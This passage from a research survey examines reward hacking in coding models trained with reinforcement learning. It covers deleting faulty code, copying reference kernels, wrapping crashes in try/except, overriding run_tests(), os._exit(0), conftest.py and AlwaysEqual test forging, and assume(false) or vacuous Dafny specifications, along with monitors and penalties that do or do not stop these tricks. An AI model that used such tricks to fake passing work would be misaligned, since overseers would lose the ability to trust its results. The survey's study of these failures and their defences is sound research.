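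The main version made 1,854 of 6,975 student programs compile (26.6%) and resolved 6,652 of 16,766 error messages (39.7%). Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with 23.3% and 30.8% for DeepFix, based on updated figures from DeepFix's website. The original DeepFix paper reported fixing 27% of programs, which would put DeepFix slightly ahead on that measure, but the main version resolved more error messages under either set of figures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Syntactic Error Repair in Student Programs* (Gupta, Kanade and Shevade, 2019) describes a later version that learned without any examples and fixed 24.4% of programs.

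The restriction also limits what RLAssist can repair. If a student forgets to declare a variable, no amount of punctuation will declare it. Nor does the restriction guarantee that a repair is correct. This program lacks one closing brace:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main() {
    int i, sum = 0;
    for (i = 1; i <= 3; i++) {
        sum = sum + i;
    printf("%d", sum);
    return 0;
}
```

If the agent inserts the brace before `printf`, the program adds the numbers from 1 to 3 and prints 6. If it inserts the brace at the end, `return 0` becomes part of the loop, and the program prints 1 and stops. Both versions compile and earn the reward of 1. The published results count a program as fixed when it compiles, so they don't show how often RLAssist chose the wrong place.

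### One edit can hide or reveal several errors

DeepFix and RLAssist both use the number of compiler errors to judge whether an edit helped. This assumes that a program with fewer errors is closer to being correct, which is often false. *TransRepair* (2022) describes how a C compiler checks a program's grammar separately from its names and types. If the compiler cannot parse part of a program, it may never check the names and types there.

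Suppose a student forgets a semicolon and then uses two variables, `m` and `k`, that do not exist:

```c
int n = 3
printf("%d %d", m, k);
```

The compiler GCC reports one error, the missing semicolon, and skips the rest of the statement. Adding the semicolon is correct, but it raises the error count from one to two, because GCC can then parse the second line and reports an error for each of the two undeclared variables.

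DeepFix would reject this edit and stop working on the program. RLAssist would also reject it if it took its error count from the compiler, but it could then try other edits. If the program already had the semicolon, deleting it would lower the count from two to one, and RLAssist would give the agent a reward of 0.045 for adding a mistake. The agent could not collect this reward repeatedly, because putting the semicolon back would raise the count again.

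Gupta and colleagues don't report any edits that hide error messages without fixing the errors. Their system can also use the true number of errors when it is known, as it is for programs with planted errors, which avoids the problem during training. The true number is unknown for real student programs, so some of the 6,652 resolved messages may have been hidden this way.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) gives a real example of one fault hiding others. A coding agent was repairing a parser and a printer, which are meant to convert programs from text to an internal form and back. Testing had found one defect, which stopped the parser on the first line. Once the agent repaired it, the parser could continue, and three more defects appeared. The agent fixed all four, and a further test on 18 million programs found no more defects. The first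 repair would have looked like a step backwards if judged by the number of known defects.

A compiler can also report more errors than a program contains. After a syntax error, the parser picks a way to continue, and a bad choice produces further errors in correct code. *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers* (2018) compares ways of choosing among equally small corrections to the text. On the same programs, a method that chose badly reported about 32% more errors than one that preferred the corrections that let parsing continue furthest. An agent rewarded for each error message it removes would receive more reward for the same repair under the worse parser.

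The reported position of an error can be just as misleading. In an example from *DeepFix*, a closing brace is missing on line 13, but GCC reports the error on line 18, the last line of the program. Penalizing the reported line, as RLTF does, would penalize correct code in this case.

The error count also doesn't measure how much work remains. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of compile errors from real projects, includes 34 errors that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all failed to repair in one setting. Few had a one-line fix. Many required consistent changes across several files, for instance when a function's declaration no longer matched its definition and calls. Such a mismatch can produce an error at every call, even though all the errors have the same cause.

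### CCrepairBench pays only for genuine fixes

A reward based on the number of errors can mislead even an agent that may edit only punctuation. A language model that can rewrite the whole program can remove errors by deleting the faulty code. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested what such a model does when the reward depends only on whether the program compiles. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to repair short C++ programs, most of which another model had written to trigger a particular compile error.

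Their safeguard is a larger language model that judges each repair. It reads the original program, the compiler error and the proposed repair, then classifies the repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. A genuine fix earns 0.5, and another 0.5 if it compiles. All other repairs earn nothing, even if they compile.

Suppose the faulty program is:

```cpp
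int main() {
    int total = "12";
    return total;
}
```

Replacing `"12"` with `12` would earn a reward of 1. Emptying the body of `main` would also produce a valid program, but the judge should classify it as a trivial deletion, so it would earn 0. Under a compile-only reward, both repairs would earn the same.

Sun and colleagues varied the judge's share of the maximum reward, which was 1. The table also includes the untrained model and a model trained by supervised learning on about 14,000 correct repairs.

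| Training | Compiles (%) | Genuine fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Supervised | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| Reward with 0.9 from the judge | 81.1 | 69.4 |
| Reward with 0.5 from the judge | 81.9 | 70.8 |
| Reward with 0.1 from the judge | 33.5 | 27.6 |
| Reward with nothing from the judge | 97.0 | 0.9 |

The last row is some of the clearest evidence of gaming in this line of research. After training, the model's code almost always compiled but almost never repaired the fault. Of the repairs that compiled, 96% were trivial deletions. Before training, the model had produced genuine fixes about half the time, so the reward made it stop using a skill it already had. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 was too weak to prevent this.

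The row for 0.1 is harder to explain. A genuine fix that compiles should still have earned the full reward, yet the model scored worse on both measures than it had before training. Sun and colleagues give no reason, and with one result per setting, the drop could be due to a failed training run. The formula is also unclear about the last row. As published, it rewards compilation only when the judge's score is above zero, so a judge's score of 0 would leave no reward. The results make sense only if that version rewarded every program that compiled.

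The gain from 49.9% to 70.8% is less certain than the collapse, because the same judge provided the reward and measured the result. Some of the gain may come from the agent learning to produce repairs that the judge rates highly. To check the judge, five experts classified 100 repairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the experts scored 0.602, and the experts' agreement with each other scored 0.592. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another expert, but the experts often disagreed about what counts as a genuine fix.

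### Half credit for code that compiles

CCrepairBench gives a deletion that compiles the same score as a program that doesn't compile. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, instead gave such deletions partial credit, so that the model would still learn something on problems it could not solve. They tried this on compile errors from a company's internal build system. Their agent could read and edit files, run commands and compile the project, but it had no tests to run.

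An attempt scores 0 if the project does not compile, 0.5 if it compiles but the repair is wrong, and 1 if it compiles and the repair is right. Li and colleagues use a language model, Kimi-K2.5, to compare each repair with the developer's own fix. A repair counts as right if it is functionally equivalent to that fix, even if the text differs. They also removed from the data every case where the developer had only deleted code, so deletion alone was never the reference answer.

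Their concern was that an agent could comment out the faulty code, replace a function with a stub (an empty stand-in) or make it return early. Under the three-level reward, an agent that can always do this earns 0.5 every time. If real attempts compile with probability $c$ and are right with probability $p$, they earn $0.5c + 0.5p$ on average, which is more than 0.5 only when

$$c + p > 1.$$

Before training, the model was right 38.5% of the time. During training, about 30% of attempts compiled without being right. If both figures applied at the start, $c$ would have been about 0.685 and the sum about 1.07, so real attempts would have earned slightly more reward than a stub. On harder errors, where the model rarely succeeds, the stub would still earn more.

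The full system raised accuracy from 38.5% to 53.5%. When the reward depended only on compilation, the share of attempts that compiled rose sharply early in training and later fell back, while accuracy did not improve. We would expect this pattern if the agent learned to silence errors, but Li and colleagues do not report how many repairs were stubs or deletions. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of deletion than CCrepairBench's, although the task is more realistic.

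Part of the gain came from a second signal, in which a language model scores each step of an attempt. Rewarding single steps can easily go wrong. An agent that earned a bonus each time it ran the compiler, for example, could keep running it and never finish the repair. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping the step scores out of the reward. The scores only determine how strongly training adjusts each step within an attempt, so extra steps cannot raise the total reward. With this signal, accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average attempt fell from 23.5 steps to 17.

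### Current coding agents still delete

These experiments used small models or trained directly on the faulty reward. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) studied agents based on much stronger models, without further training. The agents reviewed 25 proposed code changes in open-source projects. Each change added a small feature and contained at least one planted violation of the project's rules, such as console output where the project forbids it. Each model worked on every change five times, giving 125 runs per setting.

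In one setting, the agents had to find and fix the violations on their own. In the others, CodeAssure, a commercial checker, gave them the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. The checker can also warn an agent that has removed a file belonging to the new feature. The table shows how many runs eliminated every violation but removed the feature, usually by deleting or emptying a file.

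| Model | Alone | With checker, no deletion warning | With checker and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The largest model, working alone, removed the feature most often. It eliminated the violations in 80% of its runs but repaired them in only 45%. A reward that checked only for violations would also have rewarded the 35% of runs that eliminated them without a repair.

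Not all of these deletions are gaming. Wynter had asked the agents working alone to fix any problems while keeping the change small, and an agent might reasonably conclude that a file that breaks the rules does not belong in the project. The agents also had no compiler or tests to check a more ambitious repair. The middle column is closer to reinforcement learning, because the agents in that column had a list of violations to clear and nothing to discourage deletion.

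The deletion warning worked well, but Wynter's company develops the checker, so an independent test would be useful. The warning also covers only one kind of deletion. An agent that kept the file but removed the faulty function would not trigger it, and the study's first measure would count this as a repair as long as some code remained. Wynter therefore built the repaired projects and checked that the feature was still there. On this stricter measure, the largest model's success rate with the checker fell from 100% to 93%, and the smallest model's from 86% to 69%.

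## Later coding models that caught exceptions and overwrote tests

Researchers on several projects in 2025 and 2026 published tricks that models had learned during training to game a reward. Most of these tricks made a failed attempt look like a complete success, rather than turning a bad failure into a milder one, so they would also earn a binary reward.

### Kevin copies the program it should replace

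*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Each task supplies a working reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and the model has to write a faster replacement in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code. The tasks come from Level 1 of the KernelBench benchmark, which covers single operations such as matrix multiplication, and Level 2, which covers short sequences of them. The prompt forbids most of PyTorch's neural-network module.

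A kernel that fails to compile, crashes or gives a wrong result scores 0. A correct kernel scores

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where $T$ is the running time. All failures score the same, so this is a binary reward with a bonus for speed.

The reference program is itself a correct answer, so a model can score well by copying it. A copy runs at the reference's speed and scores 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model writes itself scores only 0.8 if it takes twice as long. Before training, the starting model QwQ-32B wrote a kernel as fast as the reference in only 3% of its runs on the test tasks, with up to eight successive attempts per run.

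In early experiments with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Baronio and colleagues often saw three tricks. The model copied the reference, or defined its program as a subclass of the reference so that it inherited the working code. It also wrapped a broken kernel in a `try` statement, roughly like this:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    try:
        return my_kernel(x)
    except Exception:
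        return torch.relu(x)
```

If `my_kernel` crashes, PyTorch computes the answer and the program counts as correct. Catching the exception can also hide a compile error, because the Python program compiles the CUDA code while it runs. It earns the full reward for a correct program, whereas in CodeRL catching an exception would have turned a crash into a wrong answer and raised the reward by 0.3.

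In their blog post *Kevin-32B*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) attribute the gaming to tasks that were too hard for the model. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and the other is a copy, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. The small model failed to learn the task.

Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B partly to fix this. They also gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's neural-network functions or contained `try`, `except` or `pass`. (The subclass trick used `pass` as its empty body.) The larger model still took a shortcut on Level 2, writing kernels for the simple steps and leaving the expensive one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Stricter checks for PyTorch operators stopped this.

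These rules check only the program's text. They reject legitimate uses of `try`, and they would accept a subclass that inherits the reference but has some other harmless statement in its body. Baronio and colleagues do not report that the model wrote one.

They also fixed a fault in KernelBench by running the tested kernel before the reference implementation. The benchmark had run the reference first, and the tested kernel could then reuse the memory that still held the reference's output, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass.

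The final model, Kevin, produced a correct kernel for 82% of 100 unseen tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, counting a task as solved if any of 16 runs succeeded. The share of individual runs that succeeded rose from 11% to 46%, and the average speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times the reference. The evaluation also checked for gaming, so plain copies cannot explain the gain. But Baronio and colleagues did not train the same model without the checks, so the size of the checks' effect is unknown.

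### Credit for kernels that only compile

Many failed kernels needed only a small syntax fix to work but still scored 0, so Baronio and colleagues tried an error-graded reward that gave extra credit to kernels that compiled or ran. The model over-optimized for these steps and produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. The researchers give no counts, and in their blog post they say more cautiously that such rewards "may distract" smaller models from the real goal.

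They found another way to give a failed attempt credit. During training, the model sees the error message and can revise its kernel, for four attempts in total. Each attempt earns its own score plus a discounted share of the later ones:

$$R_t = S_t + 0.4\,S_{t+1} + 0.4^2\,S_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the first kernel does not compile, the second is correct and as fast as the reference, and all later attempts fail, the first kernel gets a reward of 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. If neither the first kernel nor any later one works, the first gets no reward, even if it compiles. The reward for a failed kernel therefore depends on whether the model can repair it, regardless of the type of error. Breaking the first kernel on purpose lowers its reward, because a correct first attempt would also receive its own score.

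With this reward, the model kept improving past the point where single-attempt training had levelled off. The benefit was in kernel speed. A model trained on single attempts also solved 82% of the test tasks, but its best kernels averaged only 0.85 times the reference's speed.

### TritonRL checks what the kernel does

Triton is a GPU language that is easier to write than CUDA. The model AutoTriton learned to write it from a reward that required correct output and the marker `@triton.jit`, which labels a function as a Triton kernel. The model could earn this reward with a kernel that did no useful work. The later paper *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which PyTorch multiplies two matrices and the Triton kernel only copies the result.

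TritonRL gives such programs no reward. One check tests for real calls to Triton kernels and for reliance on PyTorch, and a language model judges whether the kernel performs the task. The table shows the percentage of KernelBench tasks that each model solved within ten attempts, with and without these functionality checks. TritonRL has two versions, one first trained on examples written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other on examples written by GPT-OSS 120B.

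| Model | Level 1, unchecked | Level 1, checked | Level 2, unchecked | Level 2, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without Triton training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 examples only | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| TritonRL, DeepSeek-R1 examples | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS examples only | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| TritonRL, GPT-OSS examples | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

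On Level 1, the checks lowered AutoTriton's score by 30 points and TritonRL's by at most 3. Woo and colleagues take this as a sign that TritonRL learned to write genuine kernels.

The Level 2 results are less encouraging. The version taught by DeepSeek-R1 drops from 77% to 23%, the same 54-point gap as before reinforcement learning. The checked reward therefore improved the model without making it rely less on invalid solutions, possibly because the reinforcement learning used only Level 1 tasks. The version taught by GPT-OSS had a much smaller gap from the start, which suggests that the teacher's examples mattered more here than the reward.

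A large gap also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat. Qwen3-8B and Claude 3.7 had no training on this reward, and both lost more than 50 points on Level 2. A model may call PyTorch simply as a sensible way to do part of the job. The Level 1 results are better evidence that training had an effect. Woo and colleagues found that AutoTriton and another specialized model, KernelLLM, produced more invalid kernels there than the models they were trained from. KernelLLM had only supervised training, so a faulty reward is not the only possible cause.

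Because the same judge helped set the reward and measure the result, Woo and colleagues repeated the Level 1 evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The scores changed by only 1 to 3 points.

### Dr. Kernel checks whether the kernel runs

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) record which Triton kernels run instead of using a language-model judge, which they consider too imprecise. They count an attempt that launches no Triton kernels as incorrect. They check both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes because one program had skipped the real computation in training mode, the default, and so appeared much faster than it was.

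With the check in place, the share of gamed attempts on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3% during training. On Level 1 it was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. These percentages cover only tricks the check can detect. When Liu and colleagues removed the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

That limitation matters for AutoTriton's Level 2 results. Liu and colleagues count 30.6% of its kernels as correct and at least as fast as the reference, but Woo and colleagues accept a solution for only 1% of the tasks. A kernel that runs but handles only a trivial step passes the execution check, but a judge can reject it for leaving the main work to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from gaming. In one of their examples, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time.

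They addressed it by changing the reward for a correct attempt from $1 + \text{speedup}$ to

$$R = 1 + \text{speedup} + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}},$$

where the last term is the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. Consider a program that leaves everything to PyTorch and adds one tiny kernel. It earns about 2 under either formula. An honest kernel that does the whole job at half the reference's speed earns 1.5 under the old formula and 2.5 under the new one, so honest work now pays better even when it is slow.

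Could a model inflate the last term by slowing its kernel down? Let the reference take one unit of time, the remaining PyTorch code $r$ and the model's kernel $k$. Below the cap of 3 that Liu and colleagues place on the speedup, the two variable terms add up to

$$\frac{1}{r+k} + \frac{k}{r+k} = \frac{1+k}{r+k}.$$

The sum falls as $k$ grows whenever $r$ is less than 1, so once the kernel has replaced some real work, taking longer reduces the reward. If the program keeps the entire reference, $r$ is 1 and the sum stays at 1, however long the useless kernel takes. Liu and colleagues also discard attempts where the model's kernels take less than 30% of the GPU time. Together, the two changes clearly raised the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference.

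### A small model replaces its tests

Another group of researchers built an environment to study gaming directly, using medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. The environment defines this function before it loads the model's code, so the model can replace it:

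```python
def run_tests():
    pass
```

The replacement checks nothing and raises no error, so any solution passes. A pass earns 3 points, and correct formatting earns another 0.5. The researchers counted an attempt as gaming if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model gamed the tests or tried to in only 0.09% of its attempts, or about once every four training steps at 256 attempts per step. That was often enough for training to reinforce the behavior, and in every run without a safeguard, the model was gaming the tests heavily within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its answers were gamed, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. In some runs, the model later shifted from such correct answers to purely gamed ones.

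The model found several versions of the trick. Some functions returned immediately. Others printed the results without checking them, tested only the easy examples from the problem description, or used wrong expected answers that matched the faulty solution.

Confusion about what `run_tests()` was for could explain part of the 79%. When the prompt explained that the function checks the answers and raises an error if one is wrong, the rate fell to about 21%. That figure comes from a single run, but it shows that the model still learned the trick when the purpose was clear.

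The researchers tested two ways of using a monitor that flags gaming. A *penalty* subtracts 3 points from each flagged attempt, and *screening* leaves flagged attempts out of the update. They tried an exact monitor, the same monitor with deliberate errors added, a *probe* that reads the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained with each setup three times.

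| Safeguard during training | Gaming after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Exact monitor, penalty | About 0% |
| Exact monitor, screening | 0.9% |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average; one run learned to game |
| Probe, penalty | 0% |
| Probe, screening | One run learned to game |
| Language-model judge, penalty | No widespread gaming, but weaker coding |
| Language-model judge, screening | Two runs learned to game, and weaker coding |

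With the exact monitor, the models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers had no firm explanation for this.

The 90% accurate monitor failed in one run because the penalty was too small. A gamed attempt earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if the monitor missed it, for an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so gaming still earned a higher reward than an honest failure. In general, if a pass is worth $R$ and the monitor catches a share $d$ of gamed attempts, the penalty must exceed $R/d$, which is 3.33 points here. A larger penalty would also do more damage whenever the monitor mistakenly flagged an honest attempt.

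Screening removes attempts that the monitor flags as gamed, but it still reinforces correct answers that also replace the tests, so the model keeps replacing tests. When the monitor flags many attempts, the few gamed ones it misses make up a larger share of the update.

The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which they told the model during training to exploit the tests and removed that instruction afterwards. The aim was for the model to associate the trick with the instruction. After training, some models rarely gamed the tests, while others almost always did.

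### Other ways to forge a pass

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes three more tricks that work against ordinary Python tests. A program can call `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process with the code for success before any test has checked an answer. GenProg's libtiff scripts, which looked only at the exit code, had the same weakness. A program can also supply a file called `conftest.py`, which the testing tool pytest loads automatically, and use it to report every test as passed. Or it can return an object that claims to equal everything:

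```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A test that compares this object with the correct answer, whatever that is, will pass.

Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model had learned such tricks in the company's production coding environments. They had first told the model about the tricks through prompts or training documents, so the result shows that training reinforces a trick the model already knows. It does not estimate how often a model would discover one unaided.

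### Forged success and partial credit

Gaming can aim at the full reward or at a consolation prize. The cases above divide as follows.

| Observed behavior | What it earned |
|---|---|
| Kevin's early models copied or inherited the reference | Full success |
| They caught a crash and ran the reference instead | Full success |
| QwQ-32B left the hard operation in PyTorch | Full success |
| AutoTriton wrote kernels that never ran | Full success |
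| Qwen3-4B replaced its tests | Full success |
| Anthropic's model faked passing tests | Full success |
| Kevin's error-graded version wrote kernels that only compiled | Partial credit |

The fixed strings that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found in their Lua experiment are also a case of partial credit. The deletions in CCrepairBench don't fit either description neatly, because the code did compile, and the reward required only that.

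The two problems need different remedies. Removing the grades for failed attempts would have stopped the kernels that only compile, but would not have stopped Qwen3-4B from replacing its tests. Preventing that requires a grader that the model's code cannot alter, or a reliable monitor.

Error grading would not have reduced the advantage of forged successes much either. In a group of 16 attempts where one fakes a pass and scores 1, the fake gets an advantage of about 3.9 if the 15 failures all score 0. If seven of the failures score 0.1 instead, its advantage is still about 3.8.

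Gaming of partial credit is probably rarer in this table because few of these systems offered partial credit. Kevin's final reward and the rewards in AutoTriton and the LeetCode environment gave no extra credit for a milder failure. The table therefore cannot show which kind of gaming would be more common if both were possible.

### Do coding models catch too many exceptions?

Programmers often complain that AI models wrap code in needless `try` statements. In an October 2025 post on X, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025) called models "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suggested that reinforcement learning was the cause. The post is an opinion and gives no data.

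The closest measurement is from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for code that hides its own failures. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, compared with 0.242 for the human files. But swallowed exceptions are only one of several kinds of problem the scan counts, and the two sets of files come from different projects.

Other studies suggest instead that AI-generated code often lacks adequate error handling. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined 450 scripts for construction safety and found error handling in 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's, 21.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 23.3% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023) tested ChatGPT and found incomplete exception handling in 81 of 92 tasks, although it also lists the overuse of `try` statements as a problem. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta,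 Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions and found that the AI versions had about half as much branching as the human ones. Branching is only an indirect measure of exception handling, but code with many needless handlers would probably have more of it.

These studies mostly cover smaller or older models, so they do not refute complaints about newer ones. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 code changes submitted by coding agents and found that tests most consistently missed error-handling code, with up to 86% of it untested in Java and 81% in Python. Needless handlers would produce this pattern because nothing triggers them, but so would useful handlers for rare errors.

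None of these studies traces the behavior to a reward that penalizes crashes. Parris proposes a related cause, which is that human raters mark down a crash more than a wrong answer, but scans only finished files. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a binary reward and once with a lower score for crashes than for wrong answers, and count the exception handlers each version writes.

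Kevin's early models learned to catch exceptions without an extra penalty for crashing. Their reward gave a crash and a wrong answer the same score of 0, but catching exceptions still paid off because the code in the `except` branch returned the right answer.

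## Dafny and Verus: programs graded by a verifier

A *program verifier* tries to prove that a program meets a written *specification* on every possible input, not just on a set of test inputs. Dafny, a language from Microsoft Research, has a verifier built in, and Verus adds one to Rust. A model can't pass a verifier by hard-coding the answers to a few tests, but it can still cheat by changing what the verifier has to prove.

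### A correct verdict on a worthless specification

This Dafny method counts up to `n`:

```dafny
method CountTo(n: int) returns (i: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures i == n
{ i := 0; while i < n invariant i <= n { i := i + 1; } }
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which limits the inputs a caller may supply. The `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, which must hold when the method ends. The verifier cannot run the loop for every `n`, so the programmer supplies an *invariant*, a condition that must hold before the loop starts and after each pass. Here `i <= n` holds at the start because `i` is 0 and `n` is at least 0. It still holds after each pass because the loop adds 1 to `i` only while `i` is below `n`. When the loop stops, `i` is not below `n`, so the invariant implies that `i` equals `n`.

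Dafny turns each of these steps into a *proof obligation*, a formula that must be true, and passes it to an automatic solver. A Dafny author usually writes only hints, such as invariants, whereas a Lean author writes the steps of the proof.

If we weaken the postcondition to `ensures i >= 0`, the body `{ i := 0; }` verifies, and so does one that always returns 7. Both verdicts are correct, but they no longer show whether the method counts to `n`. An impossible precondition such as `requires n > n` is worse. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, every program then satisfies the specification, because no input meets the precondition. A model can also keep the original specification and end the body with `assume i == n;`, which makes the verifier accept the result without proof.

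Models write weak specifications even when no reward encourages it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a problem that requires pairing numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only ruled out pairs of two even numbers, so it accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) tests whether any of a method's postconditions refers to the separate specification the method is supposed to meet. In one audit, about 27% of the components that had passed Dafny's verifier failed this test. About 98% failed in another pipeline, run with Claude Opus 4.7, but that pipeline did not try to connect the postconditions to the specification.

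### AlphaVerus and the spread of `assume (false)`

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B, a now outdated model, to translate Dafny programs into Verus, which had almost no existing code to learn from. The model's weights never changed, but the system added successful translations to a pool of examples and included a sample from the pool in later prompts. This created a feedback loop like that of reinforcement learning, since a trick that worked once could appear in a later prompt.

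If no translation verified, the system revised the failed ones in a tree search. It scored each candidate $y$ by

$$s(y) = \frac{n_{\text{verified}} - \alpha\, n_{\text{errors}} - \beta\, n_{\text{warnings}}}{n_{\text{verified}} + n_{\text{unverified}}},$$

where $n_{\text{verified}}$ and $n_{\text{unverified}}$ count functions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalties for errors and warnings. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores $(2-\alpha)/3$. Adding three trivial functions that verify would raise this to $(5-\alpha)/6$ without repairing anything. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report such padding, and it would have achieved little, because the score only guided the search. A program still had to verify completely to enter the pool.

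The score helped a little. On 85 functions with human-written specifications, the system solved 23 without revision, 25 when it revised candidates without using the score to choose among them, 24 when it always pursued the best-scoring candidate, and 28 with the score-guided search.

A verified translation could still be worthless, so three filters checked each one:

- A list of rules rejected known loopholes, such as `assume (false)` and trivial preconditions.
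- A language model compared the translation with the Dafny original and rejected it if the two differed in intent or structure.
- An "exploit model" tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program verified, the system discarded the translation.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. At first, only one translation contained `assume (false)`, which makes any program verify. The trick spread through the examples until the model used it in every translation. When the researchers blocked it, the model left gaps in specifications and found a debugging feature that permits infinite loops. A list of forbidden phrases was not enough, because the model could exploit the specifications instead.

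With the filters, about 45% of the 562 source programs yielded accepted translations. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how many good translations the filters rejected. Llama solved 32.9% of the 85 functions with the resulting examples and the search, compared with 11.8% with only ordinary examples. The whole system produced this gain, so it cannot be credited to the filters alone.

### Re:Form and postconditions that say nothing

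In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write the specification for a given Dafny program, which is the part of the task that is easiest to game. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first on 3,000 examples and then with GRPO on another 4,500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications.

One version of the reward has two parts. The *syntax reward* is given if the output compiles, and the *verification reward* is given if the verifier can prove that the code meets the generated specification. Neither requires the specification to be informative. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write trivial ones. Published examples include `ensures "abc" == "abc"`, `ensures 500 <= 5000` and a condition ending in `|| true`, which is always true.

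Other weak specifications look more sensible. One program searches a grid for the square marked `p`. The reference postcondition requires the returned square to contain a `p`, but the trained model's version requires only that the coordinates lie between −1 and the size of the grid.

To prevent this, Yan and colleagues added a *subset reward* for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If $P$ is a precondition and $Q$ a postcondition, the verifier must prove

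$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{gen}} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{gen}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}}).$$

The generated specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and its postcondition must guarantee at least as much as the reference's. Trivial clauses such as `"abc" == "abc"` fail because they imply nothing about the program. An impossible precondition also fails because it excludes inputs that the reference allows.

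These formulas alone would accept `ensures false`, since a false statement implies anything. The verification reward discourages this, because code normally cannot satisfy an impossible postcondition. Yan and colleagues also trained a version without the verification reward. Its specifications still verified more often than before reinforcement learning, so it did not switch to impossible postconditions on a large scale.

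The table shows results on 512 programs kept out of training. The last column is the verification rate minus the share of specifications that are as strong as the reference. It is a lower bound on the share that verify but are not as strong as the reference.

| Model and training | Verifies (%) | As strong as reference (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, supervised only | 33.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
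| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8 | 20.7 | 72.1 |
| 0.5B, with subset reward | 65.8 | 30.1 | 35.7 |
| 14B, supervised only | 62.9 | 34.2 | 28.7 |
| 14B, verification reward | 92.6 | 37.3 | 55.3 |
| 14B, with subset reward | 85.9 | 55.3 | 30.6 |

With the verification reward, the smallest model's programs passed the verifier as often as those from a model 28 times its size, which suggests that the verification rate no longer measured skill. Not all the specifications weaker than the reference are vacuous, since one may lack only a single clause and still be useful.

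The subset reward lowered the 14B model's verification rate by 6.7 points and raised the share of strong specifications by 18 points. It also requires a reference specification for every training program, and it cannot detect a weakness that the reference shares. *DafnyCert* (2026) looks for weak specifications by altering the program. It keeps the altered versions that still verify and runs them to check whether the specification permits the wrong behavior. *SpecRL* (2026) bases part of its reward on tests, for a similar reason. Its example is a method that finds the largest element of an array, with a postcondition so weak that any sufficiently large number would satisfy it.

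### Grading proof obligations with a fixed specification

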